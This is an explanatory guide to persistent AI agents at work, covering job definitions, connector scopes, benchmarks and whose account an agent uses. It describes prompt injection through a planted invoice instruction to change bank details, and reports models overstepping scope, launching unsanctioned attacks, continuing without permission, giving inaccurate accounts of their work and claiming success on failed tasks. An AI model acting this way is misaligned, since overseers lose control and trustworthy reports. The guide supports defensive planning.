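# Persistent AI agents at work: defining their job, access, review points and ownership

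## What changes when an assistant keeps working between conversations

A persistent AI agent is an AI system that keeps working on assigned tasks between conversations, with its own computer, connected applications, memory and schedule. Unlike an ordinary chat assistant, which answers a message and waits for the next one, it carries on after the person closes the window. It may read new mail overnight, have a draft ready by morning and send a question when it meets something it cannot settle. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and a number of smaller companies announced or released agents of this kind. OpenAI calls its version a dot and describes it in the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) as an agent that can "take on ongoing work and keep making progress between conversations". The user gives the dot a goal, connects the applications it needs and defines what it may do by itself.

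Employers have had several years to decide whether staff may use chat assistants. Persistent assistants raise questions that chat assistants mostly did not, such as what the software may open while nobody is using it and who will notice a mistake it makes at night.

### One request, handled two ways

A hypothetical firm of 120 people receives about 400 supplier invoices a month. An accounts clerk there wants to know which of this week's invoices don't match their purchase orders.

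In a chat session, she starts the work herself by typing the question and attaching the files. The model runs on the vendor's servers and can use what she has given it, plus any application she has linked to the chat. It returns a list of mismatches. She reads the list with the invoices open beside it, so she has a fair chance of noticing if the assistant has misread an amount. The work stops when she closes the window, leaving a transcript, perhaps a few saved preferences, and whatever she copied elsewhere. The assistant won't check next week's invoices until she asks again.

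With a persistent agent, she makes the request once, as a standing instruction to check each invoice against its order and tell her about any differences. After that, the agent starts work at scheduled times or when an email arrives. It runs on a machine in the vendor's data centre, which stays on when her laptop is shut, and it reaches the mailbox and the accounting system through connections she approved on the first day. Each run leaves files on the agent's computer, notes in its memory, draft emails and possibly altered records. The connections also stay live overnight, when nobody is watching.

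According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a user can open a dot's computer at any time to see what it is doing. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* adds that the product lists each activity as in progress, scheduled or completed. But the clerk still has to go and look, usually after the agent has acted. If the agent has wrongly learned to ignore delivery charges, it will repeat the mistake on every invoice until somebody notices, whereas in a chat the mistake would spoil only one answer.

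The boundary is somewhat blurred because some request-driven products also run for a long time. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), can stay with a project for hours. It still begins with a request and ends with a finished spreadsheet or document, while the clerk's invoice check has no set end point. A chat stops if the person does nothing, but a persistent agent continues until somebody decides to stop it or its access or allowance runs out.

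### The four parts

The cloud computer is a virtual machine or container (a walled-off share of a larger machine) with files and usually a browser. TechRadar presents this arrangement as a protection, since an agent's mistakes on its own computer leave the user's computer untouched. This protects the user's files but not necessarily their accounts, because a mail service will carry out a deletion wherever the request comes from. Gizmodo, in a piece discussed below, mentions an agent that deleted a person's entire inbox overnight. Engadget notes that users can also remove the separation by connecting a dot to their own PC and letting it control that machine.

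An administrator who reviews only the list of connected applications will underestimate what an agent with a browser can reach. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, uses a browser to work with websites that have no connector, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). A dot can do the same, and with the user's approval it can fill in a login from a password manager, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

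A connector is a link that lets the agent read from or act in another application. Vendors use different terms. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* uses "app" for the integration that connects ChatGPT to outside data and actions, and "plugin" for a package that can include apps and reusable skills. Engadget reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 applications.

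Most connectors work in roughly the same way. The clerk presses a button to connect the accounting system and signs in on that system's own page, so the agent product never receives her password. The page then shows her what the agent product is requesting, for example permission to read invoices but not to approve payments. If she agrees, the accounting system issues an access token, a long string of characters that the agent product stores and sends with every later request. The accounting system carries out a request only if the token is still valid and the operation is within the connector's scope, which is the set of operations the application allows it to perform.

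The token works even when the user is away from her desk and signed out of everything, and closing the ChatGPT window has no effect on it. It lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. In a company, two people usually have to act before a token exists. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT*, a guide for school administrators, explains that turning an app on makes it available, and that for most apps each user must then sign in to their own account. A token that grants too much access does limited harm in a chat tool, because the connection is used only when a person asks for something, but a persistent agent uses it on every run.

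Memory is what the agent keeps from one piece of work to the next, such as the clerk's corrections, her preferred format and the fact that one supplier always bills in two parts. It usually follows the user across channels. OpenAI says that a dot users text from a phone has the same memory and plugins as the dot in the ChatGPT app. Duet starts with the memory, skills and connectors already set up in the user's Claude account, so a connection the user approved for a chat assistant, which they used while present, passes to an agent that works alone. Anyone moving from the chat assistant to Duet has reason to review those connections first.

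A standing task is work that the agent starts by itself, on a schedule or when an event occurs. On the day it launched dots, OpenAI also added automations that start when something changes in a connected application. Dots also look for useful work unprompted, with read-only access while they look. An "always on" agent may only check for updates periodically. Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Duet can miss updates between checks.

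These parts make an old weakness of language models more serious. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can happen because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to separate them. A supplier's invoice might carry an instruction in small print to replace the bank details on file. A clerk would telephone the supplier, but an agent might make the change if its scope allows it. In a chat session, the clerk has to give the assistant the file before anything can go wrong. An agent that monitors a mailbox opens whatever arrives, so anybody who knows the address can put text in front of it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's safeguards will pause or stop a dot when they detect malicious instructions, but that doesn't establish how many attempts get past them.

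### An agent for one person and an agent for a team

Dots and Duet are typical personal agents. Each works for one user, learns that person's habits and acts through their applications. The Indian Express observes that such agents work best when users give them broad access to their data, apps and accounts, so cautious limits on access can make them less useful.

Some agents belong to a team rather than to one person. OpenAI made its workspace agents generally available to Business, Enterprise and Edu customers on 22 May 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe them as agents that one colleague builds and the whole team can use. The builder can restrict which actions an agent takes in each application, and administrators can see its activity. The 29 September entry in the same notes introduced team tasks, which are recurring work whose results and instructions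 several authorised people can review and update, so that the task does not depend on one person. A team owner can switch on a shared connection for a team task, and the account behind that connection determines what the task can read and do. OpenAI has also previewed specialist dots, which have their own identity and credentials.

If the clerk's personal agent checks the invoices, her colleagues cannot correct its instructions while she is on holiday, and its access changes whenever hers does. The firm has to pay its suppliers whoever is in the office, so a team task seems a better fit, although its shared connection may show some colleagues more than their own accounts would. A personal agent is the more natural choice for the clerk's own work, such as preparing her for Monday's meetings.

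### How the products arrived

The parts of a persistent agent were introduced separately. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an assistant that carried out a user's request on its own computer. OpenAI disabled memory for it at launch and trained it to resist prompt injection, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products.

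The push towards always-on agents came from outside the large companies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people set up for themselves, became popular early in 2026, and Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* credits it with making the always-on assistant the feature that everyone else was pursuing. OpenClaw often ran on a spare machine at home, such as a Mac mini, with deep access to files and settings. In February the AI search company Perplexity launched Computer, which worked in the cloud and could continue for hours or even months. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, described it as an OpenClaw for everyone else. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told her that the local approach resembled malware in how easily it could damage data or expose secrets. He was selling a competing product,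 but the later agents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all run on cloud machines too.

Workspace agents followed in May and ChatGPT Work in July. On 8 September Meta released Muse, a personal agent that runs on a dedicated cloud computer, in the United States, with most uses free. The Indian Express reported an estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks. By the end of the month, the newspaper also listed Grok Bot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Microsoft's Autopilot and a start-up called Instinct among the competitors.

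OpenAI launched dots on 29 September at its developer conference, where some of the live demonstrations stumbled. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot identified the missing invoice, prepared it and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI chose this example, which shows how a dot is meant to behave but not how often it does so. Riley also reports that OpenAI had tried specialist dots internally on procurement and invoice processing, and that customers would begin with focused pilots.

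Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, aimed at professionals and small-business owners. It remains a research preview with a waiting list for individual subscribers in the United States. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* notes that the Team and Enterprise plans do not include it, so the 120-person firm could not buy it for a department. Google describes its Gemini Spark as a "24/7 personal AI agent", according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Amazon has so far mattered to this market mainly as the owner of a website where agents could shop. It blocked Muse from the site, citing privacy and security, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that it is talking to other firms that want to run shopping agents. An agent may therefore be unable to do a job the customer has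 approved if a site like Amazon's blocks it.

The products that an employer is most likely to compare differ chiefly in whose access they use.

| Agent | Whose account it uses | Where it runs | Limits on acting alone | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dot | The user's connected apps and, with approval, saved logins | Its own cloud computer; also the user's PC if the user links it | Built-in rules and the user's own rules; the user approves every purchase | Engadget, OpenAI |
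| Claude Duet | The user's Claude account and its connectors | Its own virtual machine in the cloud | Asks before it sends messages, pays, signs or deletes; may not trade securities or move money between accounts | Business Today, ETV Bharat |
| Team task in ChatGPT Enterprise | The account behind the team's connection | Within ChatGPT, on a schedule or trigger | Tools that the company has approved | OpenAI |
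| Specialist dot (pilots) | An identity and credentials of its own | A cloud computer | A single defined job | Riley |

### From off by default to on by default

At launch, OpenAI offered dots to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans in selected markets. The Pro release excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. For Enterprise customers, dots were a beta feature that was off by default. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026), staff in those organisations, and in education and healthcare, got dots only after an administrator enabled them.

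Nine weeks later, almost all of this had changed. On 19 November, OpenAI opened dots to every Business Standard user and began testing them with a small number of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). On 2 December, it extended them to Plus worldwide and, across plans, to the European countries it had left out. In the same announcement, OpenAI said dots were now enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise. Enterprise customers can use them at no extra cost through 13 January 2027, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

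A default of this kind does not connect any applications. An employee still has to create the dot and sign in to each one. Some related permissions are also off by default. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists scheduled tasks that start on an event as off until an administrator allows them for a given role.

The new default makes it riskier to delay decisions about scopes and owners. While access was off, an administrator could take until spring to make them, and no agents would start in the meantime. With access on, any member who has it can start an agent on terms that the member chooses. By the time the firm has a policy, it may have a dozen dots with live tokens, accumulated memory and recurring work that colleagues have begun to rely on, such as preparing a department's Monday figures. Removing them is harder than refusing permission, because the firm has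 to find each agent, revoke its connections and reassign its work. Decisions to be made "before enabling it" therefore have to be made before access opens, and for existing Enterprise customers it had opened by 2 December. A firm that has not made them can still turn the feature off while it decides. A smaller reason to decide soon is that a trial that begins after the January date may not be free.

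The agent a firm approves can also change after approval. Between September and December, OpenAI added new underlying models, text messaging for some users, logins from a password manager, and purchases for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. It says each dot will soon have an email address. It also adjusted when a dot interrupts its user. The December version is "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", according to a passage that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reproduces. Many users will welcome that change, but an administrator who made a decision based on the September description would have a somewhat different agent by Christmas, so the decision needs a review date.

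The workspace setting also does not cover personal accounts. An employee with her own Plus subscription can now create a dot at home, in Europe as well as in the United States. The controls in the firm's mail system determine whether she can connect it to her work mailbox, so an administrator who wants to prevent that has to do so there.

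## Writing down the agent's job

A firm that uses persistent agents has to decide what each one is for. "Help with invoices" is enough for a chat assistant, because the user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message. A persistent agent acting on the same instruction every day might read invoices, chase suppliers for late ones or try to pay them. The instruction is too vague for an administrator to work out which applications to connect, or for anyone to tell later whether the agent has done its job or when the job is over.

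A one-page job definition settles these points before anyone connects an application. The example below is for the firm of 120 people; the firm and all the details of its agent are invented. The agent reads the firm's invoice mailbox and matches about 400 invoices a month to purchase orders, the firm's records of what it agreed to buy and at what price. It then drafts entries for the ledger, where the firm records what it owes. Once a week it prepares a payment batch, a list of payments for a person to release through the bank.

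| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Have every supplier invoice checked against its purchase order and ready for a person to approve |
| Trigger | New mail in the invoice mailbox; Thursday morning for the weekly payment batch |
| Inputs | Invoices in that mailbox; purchase orders, ledger and supplier records in the accounting system |
| Permitted outputs | Draft ledger entries; one draft payment batch a week; questions to the accounts payable team |
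| Excluded actions | Releasing a payment; changing a supplier's bank details; anything not listed under permitted outputs |
| Test of completion | Every invoice received has either a draft entry that agrees with its order on supplier, quantity, price and total, or an open question; every line of the batch traces to a matched invoice |
| Stop and ask | No order, or several possible orders; any difference from the order; a likely duplicate; bank details that differ from those on file; a message asking for a change to the process |
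| Spending limit | $200 a month to run the agent; no purchases |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews the job |

### What goes wrong when a field is blank

The purpose guides the agent in cases that the other fields don't cover. If the clerk had written "keep the invoice mailbox clear" as the purpose, the agent could achieve it by forcing doubtful matches.

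Without a trigger, the agent may wait for a request that never comes or start work that nobody expected. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a dot not to turn a one-time request into ongoing monitoring. Otherwise, an office clerk might ask about one supplier in March, and the agent could still be watching that supplier's mail in June.

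If nobody lists the inputs, the agent uses whatever it can find, such as an old price list in a shared folder or an outdated copy of an order in somebody's email. A list of inputs also gives the administrator a starting point for deciding which connectors the job needs.

The permitted outputs and the excluded actions overlap on purpose. The list of outputs limits the agent in situations nobody foresaw. For example, the agent may not write to suppliers, because the list doesn't include that and the last exclusion rules out anything unlisted. The two named exclusions, releasing payments and changing bank details, should stay in place if the owner later widens the outputs. A released payment is hard to recover. A change of bank details can do damage even when people still release every payment, because they would approve a batch that looks correct and send the money to a fraudster.

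Without a test of completion, the firm has only the agent's word that the work is finished. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, runs a benchmark of simulated office tasks, described below. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that, in one analysis of failed tasks, Anthropic's Opus had claimed success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. The invoice agent's test depends on a count that a clerk can make herself. If 100 invoices arrived and she finds 92 drafts and 7 questions, one invoice is missing, whatever the agent has reported.

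An agent with no conditions for stopping has to guess what to do when an invoice doesn't fit. But if the conditions are too strict, and a fifth of the invoices differ from their orders by a few cents of rounding, the team will get 80 trivial questions a month and may start to approve invoices without reading the questions. The head of accounts payable can add a tolerance once she has seen which differences occur.

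The spending limit has to cover both running costs and purchases, since an agent that keeps retrying a failed login can use up the limit without buying anything. Tom's Guide also warns that an agent may treat a budget as permission to spend it. The invoice agent doesn't need to buy anything, so its job definition prohibits purchases.

Without an owner, the agent's questions go to a shared inbox where each colleague assumes someone else will answer. The owner's other duties need to be decided separately. Without an end date, the agent keeps running after the firm has changed its accounting system or approval rules. An end date requires the owner to review the job and decide whether it should continue.

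### Choosing work the agent can finish

No public source gives a success rate for matching one firm's invoices to its orders. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with agreed scoring.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 tasks on a real desktop, with working copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Some tasks change when a new message arrives while the agent is working, and some include a simulated user who can answer questions. The graders examine the final state of the files and accounts, using an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

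They report both full completion, which is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, and partial credit, which is the average share of the available marks that it earned. The difference matters in accounts work, where a ledger entry with the right supplier, date and order number but the wrong amount would earn most of the partial credit, and the firm would still pay the wrong sum.

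| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

The Fable 5.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Its full-completion rate was the highest in Steel.dev's list of published results in late November 2026, which is also the source of Meta's figures. Scores have risen quickly since June, but they can't be ranked closely because the companies ran the benchmark differently. Anthropic used a later release of the tasks and corrected some of the set-up and grading. OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that used the same subset, puts these at 82 of the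 108. Anthropic reported 39.6% full completion for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, while Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, measured 31.4% in a separate run that Steel.dev lists. Some of that gap may come from Anthropic's corrections.

The failures are more useful to the head of accounts payable than the ranking, since two of the tasks resemble her work. In a purchase-order task, a chat message changed a rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. In a reimbursement task, agents read the account codes and checked the bank charges, then submitted claims with wrong fields or missing documents. In an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted incomplete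 forms instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. The models devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors.

The models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes. These models are from the first half of 2026, so the rates are probably out of date, but the drop on longer tasks is a reason to divide office work into short cases. Cost is another reason, since Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task in the benchmark's own tests, including the tasks it failed.

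Paid freelance work is harder still for agents. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on a freelance platform. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which did not yet include newer models such as Fable 5.1.

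The projects lean towards design, architecture, video and audio, so the 15.8% rate is a poor predictor of how well an agent would match invoices. But they do show how finished work can mislead a hurried reviewer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a brief for a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that would have satisfied a client who opened nothing else, but the picture was made with an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and untextured.

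A high benchmark score wouldn't show that an agent can do the job either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, which much of an ordinary job is not. Scale Labs also excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client, whereas an accounts team spends part of its week on the phone with suppliers.

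The tasks in Zapier's AutomationBench come closest to the invoice agent's job. Each test places an agent in a small simulated company with customer records, spreadsheets and an inbox, gives it one request and checks the resulting data. In one public example, the agent must mark a sale as won, but three customers have nearly the same name, the spreadsheet contains an out-of-date exchange rate, and the rule about whom to notify is in an old email. One wrong record fails the task. In mid-November 2026, the best score on finance tasks was 60%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the best on human-resources tasks was 39%. These scores may understate what the invoice agent would achieve with a responsive team, because it can ask questions and agents in this test can't. They may also overstate it, because Zapier sells automation and wrote the tasks, and real mailboxes are probably messier.

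Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version, *AutomationBench-AA*, which gives partial credit. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon achieved 94% of the objectives on this test, but its score fell to 79.3% once violations of the tasks' rules counted against it. A company that measured only how many invoices its agent processed would get a result closer to the 94%, because it wouldn't count the rule violations.

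On this evidence, work suits an agent when it comes in short, separate cases, the facts are in known places, and somebody can check the result against a record that the agent didn't write. Invoice matching meets all of these conditions, because the purchase order existed before the invoice arrived. The weekly payment batch suits an agent less well, because a credit note or dispute that arrives on Wednesday changes what the firm should pay on Thursday, and agents handled such late changes badly in OSWorld 2.0. It is reasonable work for an agent only because the batch remains a draft. Staff should continue to handle supplier disputes and approve new suppliers, since both depend on conversations and judgements that can't be checked against a record.

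### From one step to 400 invoices

News reports often describe an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation, developed the measure mainly on software tasks. It is useful for tracking progress, but an accounts team can't use a process that fails on half its invoices, and agents succeed 99% of the time only on much shorter tasks.

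To estimate roughly how much shorter, suppose the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). That chance is 99% when *t* is about 1.45% of *h*, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% dependable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

Real office work doesn't follow the time-horizon model closely. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as tasks took people longer, and concluded that time horizons do not fit that kind of work. In OSWorld 2.0, only 11% of the tasks that people find easy were also easy for agents. So an owner can't infer from an agent's long time horizon that a five-minute invoice check is safe.

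Errors also accumulate over steps. Suppose that handling one invoice takes ten steps, such as opening the attachment, reading the supplier's name, finding the order and comparing the totals. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right 90.4% of the time (0.99^10). At 400 invoices a month, that leaves about 38 with at least one error. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the number falls to about 4, and with 95% it rises to about 160.

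The 99% figure and the independence of the steps are both assumptions. Mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that picks the wrong order will get several later comparisons wrong on the same invoice, so the same number of faulty steps affects fewer invoices. But if the agent misunderstands one supplier's layout, that supplier's invoices will always be wrong, and an average of 38 a month could hide this.

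A check lets fewer errors through but adds some reading. If it catches eight in ten of the 38 faulty invoices, about 8 get through. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 362 good ones, there are about 18 false alarms. The team would then look closely at about 49 invoices a month instead of all 400.

The most dependable checks here are ordinary calculations in the accounting system. It can confirm that the lines add up to the total, that the order number exists, that nobody has entered the invoice before and that the bank details match those on file. These checks don't repeat the language model's errors of interpretation, although they will miss a wrong order with the same supplier and amount as the right one.

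A second AI model can catch other mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a separate critic reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. It also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. Although the researchers had calibrated the judge on earlier models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a firm might use one to compare two versions of an agent, but not to count the remaining errors.

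Retries should help even more in theory, but test results suggest that they do much less in practice. If the agent noticed every failed step and tried it again once, with an independent 99% chance of success, each step would be 99.99% reliable and fewer than one invoice a month would contain an error. In Anthropic's results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks across 32 applications, Fable 5.1 passed 77.8% of tasks on a single try. If each try had been independent, with the same odds on every task, it would have passed about 99% of tasks at least once in three tries and 47% all three times. It actually passed 81.5% at least once and 73.1% all three times, so only 8.4% of tasks gave mixed results. Trying again helps when a connection drops, but rarely when the model has misunderstood the document.

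Retries can also create errors. If the connection fails just after the agent saves a draft entry, a second attempt may produce a second draft, and the firm may pay the same invoice twice. Before creating an entry, the agent should check for an existing one with the same supplier and invoice number. If it finds one it can't explain, the "stop and ask" field applies.

### Why the written job does not enforce itself

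The agent receives its job definition as text, along with the invoices and everything else it reads. A good model will usually follow the definition. But if the connector's scope includes editing supplier records, the line about bank details works only as long as the model complies. Tom's Guide makes the same point about privacy, noting that an instruction to a dot does not restrict what the dot can reach. The rights that the firm grants in each application limit the agent even when the model doesn't comply.

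OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. In late September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communicating with users about its work.

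The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. The invoice agent's owner has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that gives up whenever an order is missing saves her little time, but a more persistent one may search a colleague's mailbox for the order, or match the invoice to something similar and report success. The inaccurate accounts are just as serious for her, because they are a reason not to rely on the agent's own report to decide whether the job is done.

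Tests of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release, have had mixed results. OpenAI based one evaluation on an incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It tests whether models exceed their scope when a task is hard or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

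The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the limits but went ahead on the grounds that it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

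The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Attacking software suppliers is also very different from matching invoices. Even so, a score of zero on the vendor's own test did not predict how the model would treat a written scope in another setting. The invoice agent's definition contains the same kind of rule, that anything not listed is excluded. Before relying on this rule, the head of accounts payable should use her trial to test the agent with an invoice that asks for new bank details.

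## Choosing whose account the agent uses

The invoice agent needs an account to open the mailbox and the accounting system. That account limits what the agent can reach, and an auditor will see its name beside each draft entry in the log. If the agent signs in as the clerk, the log may not distinguish her work from what the agent did overnight. Giving the agent its own account separates the two in the log, but people who instruct the agent may then get information that they can't access through their own accounts.

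An agent can get its access in three ways. With delegated access, it acts as one particular person. With an agent identity, it has its own account, with separate credentials, rights and log entries. With borrowed rights, it serves several people and uses the rights of whoever is asking.

| | Delegated access | Agent identity | Borrowed rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | What its user can reach, within the connector's scope | What an administrator has granted to the agent's account | What the person asking can reach |
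| Name in the log | The user | The agent | The person who asked |
| Two people with different rights instruct it | Both get the user's rights | Both get the agent's rights | Each gets their own rights |
| A person's password changes | The connection may stop working | No effect | That person may have to sign in again |
| A person's role changes | The agent's reach changes too | No effect | Only that person's requests change |

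### Acting as one person

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents a personal dot as an extension of its user, and the dot's access works the same way. If the clerk has connected her own agent to the accounting system, the agent holds a token tied to her account. When an invoice arrives at two in the morning, the agent uses that token to request a draft entry. The accounting system checks that the clerk's role and the connector's scope both allow the operation, saves the draft and records her name in the log. Some applications also record the connector that sent the request, which would at least show that she didn't type the entry herself.

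Delegated access is quick to set up, and the agent can't do anything in an application that its user couldn't do there. But the firm chose her rights for her whole job, which is much wider than checking invoices. Those rights also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the firm promotes her and lets her approve entries, her agent may gain the same power without anyone deciding that it should, unless the connector's scope excludes it.

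The effects of a password change are less predictable. Some services cancel existing tokens when a user changes her password, and the agent stops until she reconnects it. Others leave the tokens working, which is a problem if she changed the password because someone had broken into her account. An administrator can find out what a service does by changing the password on a test account.

Colleagues can also use one person's rights through that person's agent. OpenAI's customer story *How Leave a Nest’s CIO caught an outdated slide with his dot* describes how George Yoshida, the chief information officer of a Japanese company, handles requests for more ChatGPT usage. His agent, called a dot, posts everyone's usage in Slack each day, and employees who have reached their limit reply to ask for more. Yoshida reviews each request and then tells the dot to change the limit. If the dot acted on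 the replies without his review, anyone in the thread could use his administrator rights by asking. The company had 44 active dots by 10 November 2026, and it would be hard to confirm that all their users are as careful as Yoshida.

### Giving the agent its own account

To set up an agent identity, an administrator creates an account for the agent in the firm's directory, the system that holds staff accounts, and gives it a role in each application. The agent product signs in with the agent's own credential, such as a secret key or a digital certificate. The application then issues a token for the agent's account, checks the agent's role at each request and records the agent's name.

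The administrator can make this role narrower than any employee's. An accounts clerk might need to edit supplier records, but the invoice agent never does, so its role can omit that permission. The agent's account also keeps working when the clerk changes her password or moves to another department, so the firm can go on processing invoices. However, no routine staff change will prompt anyone to reduce the agent's rights.

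Microsoft manages agents' accounts in Entra, the service many companies already use for staff sign-ins. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, agents that work on Microsoft's managed virtual machines have their own Entra identities, which a company can restrict more tightly than a person's.

OpenAI's specialist dots follow the same arrangement. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI's early internal tests of them included customer support and contracting. OpenAI is working with Microsoft to bring these dots into Agent 365, Microsoft's product for overseeing a company's agents. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* says the aim is to let businesses manage the dots with tools they already use. A firm offered a specialist dot should ask to see real log entries from a pilot.

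An agent's name in the log doesn't show who told it to act. If four people can instruct the invoice agent and it drafts 30 wrong entries, the accounting system will record all 30 under the agent's name. The firm needs the agent product's history to find out whose instruction caused them.

### Borrowing the rights of whoever asks

PromptQL, a company that sells bots for teams to share, has built its product around a different approach. Its bot "borrows the permissions of whoever is talking to it". An employee logs in through her firm's usual sign-in service and asks a question. The bot fetches the data with her permissions, and the action is recorded under her name. When a colleague joins the conversation and gives an instruction, the bot switches to his permissions. If neither of them has the access needed, the bot can bring in someone who does.

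This protects the original data, but the bot's output needs protection too. PromptQL lets colleagues edit the files a bot has produced and continue each other's work, and its bots write what they learn to a company wiki. If a human-resources manager asks for a summary of salaries and the bot saves it where the whole team can open it, colleagues could read it without access to the payroll system. A firm could test for this before buying by having one person ask the bot about a harmless restricted file and another person, without access to that file, look for traces of the answer.

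Borrowed rights also depend on someone being there to make a request, and nobody is when an invoice arrives at two in the morning. PromptQL provides separate access for schedules and for automatic messages from other applications. It says this access is narrow and that a customer can revoke it in one click. So even a product designed around borrowed rights needs something close to an agent identity for standing tasks.

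### How a shared agent can hand over a salary file

Suppose the firm sets up a shared agent to answer office questions. The human resources manager also wants it to prepare monthly headcount reports, so an administrator lets the agent's account read the whole shared drive, including the payroll folder. A junior marketing employee who can't open that folder then asks the agent to help draft her team's budget for next year, using current staff costs.

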